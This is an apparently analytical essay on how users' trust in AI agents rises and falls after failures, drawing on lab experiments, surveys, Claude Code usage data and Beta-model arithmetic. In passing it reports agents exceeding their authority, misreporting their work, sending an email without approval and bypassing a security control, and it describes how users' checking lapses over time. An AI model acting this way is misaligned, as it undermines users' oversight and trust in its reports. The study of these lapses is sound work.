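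People's changes in behavior after a failure are perhaps more informative than their ratings. Among those who had experienced a given failure, the most common long-term response was to give the agent clearer instructions. They tended to restrict its permissions if it had exceeded its authority, and to check its work if it had misreported what it did. One participant, whose agent had changed more than it should have, threw the work away, made the correction by hand, and from then on reviewed every change before accepting it instead of relying on the agent's summary. Yet this person rated the failure as only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again.

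In this case, people kept delegating tasks but checked more. A study that counted only delegated tasks would show no effect from the failure. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support experiment, increased checking also seemed to outlast the loss of trust.

### An email sent without a preview

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed twenty computer science students doing five tasks with OpenClaw, a real agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. The students knew chatbots well but had little experience of agents. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales.

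| Task | How successful it was | Trust | Wish for the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment was ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students said the most confusing or risky part of the task was that the agent sent the email without showing it to them first, though most of them thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning that people regret something an agent did without their approval, even though the agent did it well. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for someone to review the text.

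Delegation regret is hard to explain with any model of trust that counts successes and failures. The agent completed the task, so an unbiased learner's estimate of its reliability would rise. But the students also learned how much they could lose, since an agent that sends a good email without showing it to them first might send a bad one the same way. Quality may also have contributed, because the email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks.

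If the students did the tasks in the order listed, their trust dropped by 0.80 points after the email and returned to normal after the next task. This does not show recovery, because the ratings concern different kinds of task, and someone who trusts an agent to compare internships may not trust it with their correspondence. To measure recovery, the researchers would have had to ask the students to send another email.

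### How supervision changes with experience

Companies that run AI agents can observe how thousands of people supervise these agents. Much of the published data is about Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. For most of its history, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default.

Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely than new ones to let it act without asking. They also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reposted by The Greek Courier. More interruptions don't necessarily mean less trust, because someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to stop it, whereas someone who approves every action can refuse permission.

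The study interprets the gradual move towards automatic approval as a sign that people steadily build trust, but notes that some may just be adjusting the original settings to suit themselves. As with the survey of delegation failures, the comparison is also affected by who keeps using the agent. People who stop after a bad start never become experienced users, so experienced users could seem more trusting than beginners even if nobody's trust had changed.

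The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers the same study, reports that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. They grew steadily rather than jumping when new models came out, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agents more, or given them more ambitious tasks. But the figure covers only the longest 0.1% of turns, so most users' trust could have stayed the same.

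Independent data differ somewhat. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, found that users interrupted at a stable rate of between 3.5% and 5.2% of the time. Both findings can be true, because a steady supply of beginners could keep the overall rate level even if each person interrupted more with experience. Users also objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, so interruptions reveal only a small part of their dissatisfaction. Disappointing responses were common for these users, unlike the rare faults in Lee and Moray's plant.

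### Approval without inspection

Approvals are an even less reliable sign of trust. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of its proposed plans. Users evidently don't approve everything they see, but many probably click through routine requests without reading them.

In an experiment described in the same article, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the experimenters replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Long runs of harmless requests may have made people careless, but testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment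 can't show whether catching one makes people more careful afterwards.

Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. The change makes approval data harder to interpret, because many users now let the agent act without asking by default, whereas earlier users had usually chosen to. A failure might also reduce users' trust without leading them to change the setting.

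*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, adds evidence that people approve work they haven't properly examined. Developers who found it more demanding to monitor their agents agreed more strongly that they approved code they didn't fully understand. When asked about granting agents more autonomy, 59% called for limits on what the agent could do, a clear view of what it was doing, or a way to undo it. One wanted to be sure that "every change could be cleanly reverted when something goes wrong". Being able to undo a mistake reduces what the user stands to lose without making the agent more reliable, so people may delegate more even if they trust the agent's work no more than before.

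### What users do after a session goes wrong

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, is the closest thing to field data on failure. It examined how sessions ended after they ran into trouble, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. When the user seemed to be a novice, 19% of these sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic describes such sessions as abandoned.

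This doesn't clearly show that people with little experience lose trust more easily after a failure, because a "novice" here is someone who seems to know little about the task, not someone new to the agent. An accountant using Claude Code for the first time could count as an expert if the task was accounting. Novices may also have abandoned more sessions because they didn't know how to correct the agent, even if they still trusted it. And since a language model judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, users who gave up quickly may have seemed less expert because they gave up.

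The analysis also covers only single sessions, so it can't show whether someone who abandons a task goes on to delegate more to the agent or never uses it again. The sample would have shown little about this anyway, because it included about 235,000 people with fewer than two sessions each on average.

A company with complete records could test whether the timing of the first failure matters by following new users for several months. It could compare users whose agent failed in their first few sessions with those whose agent first failed much later, measuring how much each group delegated, checked and interrupted in the weeks after the failure. It would need to allow for task difficulty, because people who attempt harder work will see more failures and have good reason to check more. The analysis would also have to include people who stopped using the agent.

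## What follows when users see only the outcomes of an agent's tasks

Without studies that follow agent users over time, predictions about their trust have to come from simpler experiments and from arithmetic. Some of these predictions are partly tested, meaning that experiments support them for other systems or for gambles, but not for agents. The others are untested.

### One result for twenty steps

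Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to finish a task and gets each step right 99.5% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the task and errors are independent, its chance of success is

0.995^20 ≈ 0.90

Ten 20-step tasks contain 200 steps, but the user sees only ten outcomes, each a pass or a fail. Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences in task success. At 99% accuracy per step, the agent would finish 82% of tasks correctly, and at 99.9% it would finish 98%.

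Users who see only a failed result also learn little about what went wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, copy it and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A user who saw only that the server hadn't been started wouldn't know that the agent had renamed its account and never changed it back.

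With so few observations, luck strongly affects what people think of the agent. The table shows what users of the same 90% reliable agent would see in their first ten tasks, and the reliability an unbiased learner would then estimate, starting with a = 2 and b = 1 in the Beta model.

| Failures in ten tasks | Share of users | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0.92 |
| One | 39% | 0.85 |
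| Two | 19% | 0.77 |
| Three or more | 7% | 0.69 or less |

One user in ten would see a failure on the first task. Identical agents would therefore earn different reputations, even among people who reason correctly, though this prediction is untested for agents. These differences would even out slowly. The standard error of the observed success rate is about 9 percentage points after ten tasks, and it falls to 3 only after 100 tasks.

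### Weeks instead of minutes

Laboratory participants see many successes in a short time. Manzey and colleagues fitted 20 correct diagnoses into four half-hour blocks, and Yang and colleagues ran 40 trials of their memory test. Someone who gives an agent five tasks a week would need at least four weeks to see 20 successes and eight weeks to complete 40 tasks.

An unbiased learner whose trust was 0.8 needs four successes to make up for a failure, and one whose trust was 0.9 needs nine. Someone whose trust was 0.9 but who gives a failure three times the weight of a success needs 27. The next table converts these counts into calendar time.

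| Successes needed | At one trial a minute | At five tasks a week | At one task a week | Chance of no further failure on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 minutes | Less than a week | 4 weeks | 66% |
| 9 | 9 minutes | About 2 weeks | 9 weeks | 39% |
| 27 | 27 minutes | More than 5 weeks | 27 weeks | 6% |

These times assume that every task succeeds, which the last column shows is unlikely for anyone whose trust has far to recover. The trust of the person in the bottom row would probably never return to 0.9 for long, because with those weights it would settle at about 0.75 for a 90% reliable agent.

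The prediction that trust takes weeks to recover after an agent's failure is untested. Experiments measure recovery in trials, and none of those covered so far compares the same number of successes spread over minutes and over months. The extra time might help recovery if people forget how annoying the failure was, or hurt it if they remember the failure long after forgetting the routine successes that followed.

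### When one failure is enough to stop

All of this assumes that people keep delegating. Suppose Ines starts using the 90% reliable agent with a = 2 and b = 1, which gives a trust of 0.67, and stops for good if her trust falls below 0.55. Whether the agent's first failure makes her stop depends on when it happens and how heavily she weighs it.

| First failure | Trust afterwards, equal weights | Trust afterwards, failure weighs three times as much |
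|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.50 (stops) | 0.33 (stops) |
| Task 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 (stops) |
| Task 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 (stops) |
| Task 4 | 0.71 | 0.56 |

If an agent does nine tasks in ten correctly and users give successes and failures equal weight, a first failure makes them stop only if it comes on task 1, which happens to 10% of them. If a failure weighs three times as much as a success, a first failure on any of the first three tasks makes them stop, which happens to 27%. Some of the others stop after a second or later failure, bringing the total who give up on the agent to about 11% with equal weights and 37% with triple weight on failures.

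The numbers depend on how firmly people hold their first opinion. Someone who starts with a = 20 and b = 10 also has a trust of 0.67, but a failure on task 1 lowers it only to 0.65, or to 0.61 if the failure weighs three times as much. Either way, this person keeps using the agent. Early stopping should therefore be more common among people with less experience of similar agents.

Kim, Yang and Zhang partly tested this prediction. They found that an early error reduced reliance on an algorithm for longer than a late one did, as would happen if people stopped using the algorithm after it failed. But their participants were in a laboratory, and a real user can close the program and never open it again. We don't know what share of agent users leave after a first failure, or how that share depends on which task fails.

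### The hot stove effect

This kind of stopping is an instance of the hot stove effect, which Denrell and March (2001) describe in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. People repeat what has worked and avoid what hasn't. They find out when they have overestimated something because they keep using it, but if they underestimate it, they stop using it and never learn that they were wrong.

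Denrell and March show that this creates a bias against options that at first look worse than they are, especially risky and unfamiliar ones, and an AI agent is often both. They also find that the bias shrinks when people learn more slowly or remember less reliably, because such people are more willing to try again, but they also stay longer with options that really are bad.

A fixed trial period is one way to learn more slowly. Suppose users commit to finishing five tasks before deciding whether to continue. If successes and failures count equally, the share who have stopped by the end of the fifth task falls from 11% to less than 1%. If failures count three times as much, it falls from 28% to 8%. The drawback is that someone whose agent fails half the time also has to complete five tasks, when one or two might have been enough to put them off.

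Few people are likely to follow a rule as strict as "never again", but a bad impression can bias beliefs even if it only makes people use something less. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which the true average payoff is zero. A learner sees two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Although each learner simply averages the payoffs they see, 58.7% end with a negative average, because fewer payoffs follow a bad start to offset it.

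Denrell also proves that the estimates of Bayesian learners, who allow for how little they have seen, are right on average, but most of these estimates still fall below that average. So a survey could find that the typical user underrates an agent even if every user has reasoned correctly.

Partial use lets Ines recover from an early failure. Suppose that when her trust falls below 0.55, she cuts down from five tasks a week to one instead of stopping. If successes and failures have equal weight, a failure on task 1 takes her trust to 0.50, and a single success brings it back to 0.60 and returns her to normal use after about a week. If a failure weighs three times as much as a success, she needs three successes, which take at least three weeks, with a 27% chance that another failure interrupts them.

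Complete and partial stopping should therefore look similar in the first weeks and very different after a few months. Denrell's bias also disappears as evidence accumulates. The agent users who kept delegating after a failure but checked more were closer to partial stopping, though those surveys don't include people who stopped completely.

### Learning about the tasks you didn't delegate

An experiment on trust between people tested whether more feedback corrects an opinion that is too low. *Trust as a personal resource*, by Fetchenhauer, Dunning and colleagues, describes the game the experiment was based on. One player has some money, say $10, and can keep it or send it to a stranger. If they send it, it grows to $40, and the stranger either splits it equally or keeps it all. In many such studies, about 75% of strangers share the money, but people expect far fewer to.

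Participants in the experiment watched 56 videos of strangers and decided each time whether to send the money. One group never learned what the strangers did, a second learned it only when they had sent the money, as in ordinary life, and a third learned it every time. According to Fetchenhauer and colleagues, the third group's estimates became accurate, while the other two groups remained too pessimistic. The abstract of the original paper, *Why So Cynical?*, reports only that full feedback reduced the pessimism.

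The participants were too pessimistic before they saw any videos, so selective feedback can't have caused their pessimism, though it failed to correct it. An agent's first failure could create a similarly low opinion, and users who then stopped using the agent would keep that opinion.

It is easier to provide full feedback about an agent than about a stranger. An office could run the agent in the background on tasks that people had decided to do themselves, then show them both results. Someone who had given up on the agent after one bad batch would see the next nine good ones without risking anything. This remedy is untested for agents, and there is some reason to doubt it. In the rock–paper–scissors experiment by Gill and colleagues, players saw what the algorithm's advice would have won them and still tended to keep rejecting it.

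### When the first weeks go well

The 35% of users who see no failure in ten tasks risk the opposite error. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues compared 50 students who read the odds of some gambles with 50 who had to discover them by clicking on two buttons. Each click showed a sample outcome, and these students could click as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

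In one choice, students could either lose 3 points for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Of those who read the odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who had sampled outcomes. Most of this second group gambled, as if the 10% chance of a big loss hardly mattered.

Much of the difference came from which outcomes people happened to see. All 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than its odds implied took the gamble, compared with 6 of the 13 who had seen it at least that often. This result also partly tests the prediction that identical agents earn different reputations, since the same gamble looked safe to some people and dangerous to others.

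Small samples are more likely to contain too few rare events than too many. Hertwig and colleagues calculate that if 1,000 people each draw 20 times and the event has a 10% chance on each draw, 392 will see it once or never and 323 will see it three or more times. Twenty draws correspond to four weeks of using the agent.

The second half of each person's sample also predicted the final choices better, getting 75% of them right compared with 59% for the first half. If agent users also give more weight to recent experience, a failure in the first week will matter less by the third month, which would weaken any early-failure effect among people who keep using the agent.

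*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig) examined more than 70,000 choices from studies of this kind. Small samples were the main reason people chose differently from experience than from a description, but a gap remained even when the samples were accurate. The review also found that recent outcomes had extra influence only when people could decide when to stop sampling.

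Unlike gamblers, who see every loss, users may not notice every time an agent fails. A user who hasn't seen a failure for weeks has less reason to check the agent's work, and checking less means noticing fewer failures. If users count the failures they miss as successes, an agent that is 90% reliable will seem more reliable than it is.

| Share of failures noticed | Apparent reliability | Chance of noticing none in 20 tasks |
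|---|---|---|
| All | 90% | 12% |
| Half | 95% | 36% |
| One in five | 98% | 67% |

Trust can then keep rising even though the agent doesn't improve. Later failures would do less to correct that trust, because a user who has stopped checking the agent's work won't see most of them.

Some failures are also hard to recognise. Wang, Wen and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter had shut down the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that none of the agents had written. A user who received such an answer would have had no obvious sign that the run had crashed.

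Studies have only partly tested whether smooth early experience leads people to check less. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, people who had seen an early failure checked slightly more throughout. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command less often later in a session. No study has measured whether agent users check less as successes accumulate, or what share of failures they then miss.

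A late failure could be dangerous in a way that trust ratings wouldn't show. After 40 successes in a row, or eight weeks, an unbiased learner's trust is 0.977, and a noticed failure lowers it by only 2 points on a 100-point scale. The same failure on task 1 would have lowered it by 17. But suppose the user checked nine results in ten at first and now checks one in five, and has moved from tasks where an undetected mistake wastes one hour to tasks where it wastes five. The average damage from a failure has risen from 0.1 × 1 hour, or six minutes, to 0.8 × 5 hours, or four hours. These figures are invented, and the prediction that late failures lower agent users' trust only slightly but waste a lot of their work is untested.

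### When some failures cost more than others

A user who loses four hours to one failure may well react more strongly than a user who loses six minutes to one. Freel and colleagues found such an effect of severity. The Beta model can represent this by giving severe failures more weight. But for the user with 40 successes, a single failure would need more than 33 times the weight of a success before trust fell below 0.55.

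It may be more realistic to let the threshold vary. If a success saves one hour and a failure costs L hours, delegating saves time on average only when the agent's reliability is above

L / (1 + L)

Ines's threshold of 0.55 is right if a failure wastes about 1.2 hours. If it wastes 5 hours, the threshold is 0.83, and if it wastes 20 hours, it is 0.95. A user who knew that the agent was 90% reliable should give it the first two kinds of task and keep the third. So people who stop delegating some tasks after a failure that wastes many hours may have learned how much time a failure can waste, without changing their minds about the agent's reliability.

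The survey by Mittal and colleagues partly tests this prediction, though participants responded only to written scenarios. The kind of failure affected how willing they were to delegate again. Bypassing a security control was one of the two failures they rated most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, and it reduced their willingness to delegate significantly more than the other failures did. They gave a seriousness rating of only 1.83 to an agent that misdescribed the tools it had.

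The survey also suggests that users may miss serious failures more often than trivial ones, contrary to the assumption that they miss both equally often. Across the 23 kinds of failure, participants expected the ones they rated more serious to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and noticeability was −0.61). If they are right, someone who notices half of an agent's failures may notice mostly the less serious ones. The correlation could arise partly because people judge a failure to be more serious when it would be hard to notice.

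### When failures aren't independent

The calculation from 99.5% per step to 90% per task assumes that errors on different steps are independent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a similar rule, in which an agent's risk of failing is the same for each minute a human would need for the task. Under this rule, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so 90% becomes 81%. He described the evidence as only suggestive.

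Later tests have found that models complete chained tasks both more and less often than their success rates on the separate subtasks imply. In *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), 19 models carried out chains of up to 20 connected subtasks by sending requests to simulated web services. They completed the 20-subtask chains 33 percentage points more often than their success rates on the separate subtasks implied. Some of that gap may come from the test's design, because agents could often finish a chain without repeating every subtask, and successful runs typically needed only 14 requests.

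One model in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. If its errors were independent, it would have succeeded on 33.0% of the longer tasks. The paper concludes that reliability falls faster than independent errors would imply. But the average success rate for all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5%, and the same calculation gives about 34%. On average, the models therefore did better on long tasks than they would have with independent errors.

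Wang, Wen and colleagues used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs, which give some idea of how errors can be connected. The original mistake typically came less than a fifth of the way through, and the agents carried it forward. In 72% of the runs, the agents saw something before the end that contradicted the mistake, but they usually did nothing about it. Since the sample contained only failures, it can't show how often agents correct themselves.

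The final step may also be much riskier than the others. In Wan and colleagues' experiment, excluding chains that no model could pass, the agent did the work correctly in 77% of failing runs and failed only when delivering the answer. A user who sees only the result would count these runs as complete failures and might conclude that the agent couldn't do the work.

None of this changes the calculation much for users. If the agent finishes 90% of tasks correctly, 10% of users will see a failure on the first task, whether or not errors within a task are independent. Whether failures are independent from one task to the next matters more, and the evidence suggests that they aren't.

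*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) discusses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, in which agents attempted the same tasks several times. All of an agent's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Agents can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

Such differences between tasks can mislead anyone who looks only at averages. Suppose half of all short tasks have a 99% chance of success and half have a 50% chance, and doubling the length squares the chance in each case. The average falls from 74.5% to 61.5%, rather than to the 55.5% that squaring it would give. This makes the agent appear to get safer as a task goes on, even though the risk doesn't fall during any individual task. Zhao proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't establish whether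 the risk falls during a task, while repeated attempts at the same task can help to. For five leading models, Zhao's estimates suggest that the risk may even rise during a task, but only under assumptions that can't be verified from the data.

Most people probably give an agent similar tasks week after week, so they will tend to see either long runs of success or repeated failure. Suppose the agent completes 98% of tasks for 80% of users and 58% of tasks for the other 20%. The overall success rate is still 90%.

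| What users see | Every task has a 90% chance | The chance depends on the user's tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A failure on the first task | 10% | 10% |
| No failure in ten tasks | 35% | 65% |
| Success on the second task after the first has failed | 90% | 64% |

The same number of people see an early failure, but they now learn more from it. Of those whose first task fails, 84% belong to the group with harder tasks, so they have good reason to be wary. By Ines's threshold of 0.55, stopping would still be a mistake, but a much smaller one. A company that compared users with early and late failures would have to take into account that the early group would go on to have more failures. This spread between users is partly tested, since METR's data show the clustering but not what individual users experience.

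### When the agent changes

So far the agent's success rate has stayed at 90%, but developers keep replacing the models that agents run on. According to a figure cited by Wang, Wen and colleagues, the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Under Ord's rule, one doubling would raise success on a task of fixed length from 90% to about 95%, the square root of 0.9. Failures would become about half as common in seven months, during which someone who delegates five tasks a week would delegate about 150.

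Old results should then count for less than results from the new version, but they should still count for something, because a new version often shares some of the old one's weaknesses. The table shows what happens if a user keeps the starting values a = 2 and b = 1 and gives the old evidence full weight, half weight or no weight.

| Experience before the update | Full weight | Half weight | No weight |
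|---|---|---|---|
| One failure, equal weights | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| One failure, weighing three times as much | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| Twenty successes | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

For the user in the top row, giving the failure half its weight is enough to raise trust above 0.55, so they should try the agent again. The user in the second row would need to discount the failure more heavily. An update can therefore undo the hot stove effect without anyone seeing a new success, as long as the people who left hear about it and believe it.

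In the bottom row, a user with twenty successes should become slightly less confident after an update, because the new version is untested on their tasks. If updates usually improve the agent, the expected gain in reliability may outweigh this loss of confidence. But an update could make the agent worse at one particular job even if it is better overall, so a satisfied user has reason to check its work more for a while.

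How quickly a user should discount old evidence depends on how often they use the agent. If an agent stays about the same for seven months, someone who gives it five tasks a week sees about 150 results in that time, and someone who gives it one a week sees about 30. The 1 − 1/n rule gives forgetting factors of 0.993 and 0.967. An occasional user should therefore discount old results more with each new task, because more time passes between tasks.

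An experiment by Pareek and colleagues partly tested the prediction that news of an update restores trust. The news did restore trust, but the supposed update came just as the simulated AI improved. It is untested whether a real update brings back people who have stopped using an agent, or whether it prompts satisfied users to start checking again.

Better agents won't necessarily produce fewer visible failures. If an agent succeeds at 90% of its tasks, and then the length of task it can handle doubles and users give it tasks twice as long, it will still succeed at 90%. In Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, Mittal and colleagues found hints of this. The share of reported failures in which agents departed from instructions or plans fell from 31% to 21%, while the share in which they wasted resources, ran on without progress or stopped too soon rose. The researchers suggest that agents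 got better at following instructions and that people responded by delegating larger tasks. These figures are shares of all reported failures, so they can't show whether failures became rarer, but they suggest that someone who left because an agent ignored instructions would find a different mix of problems on returning.
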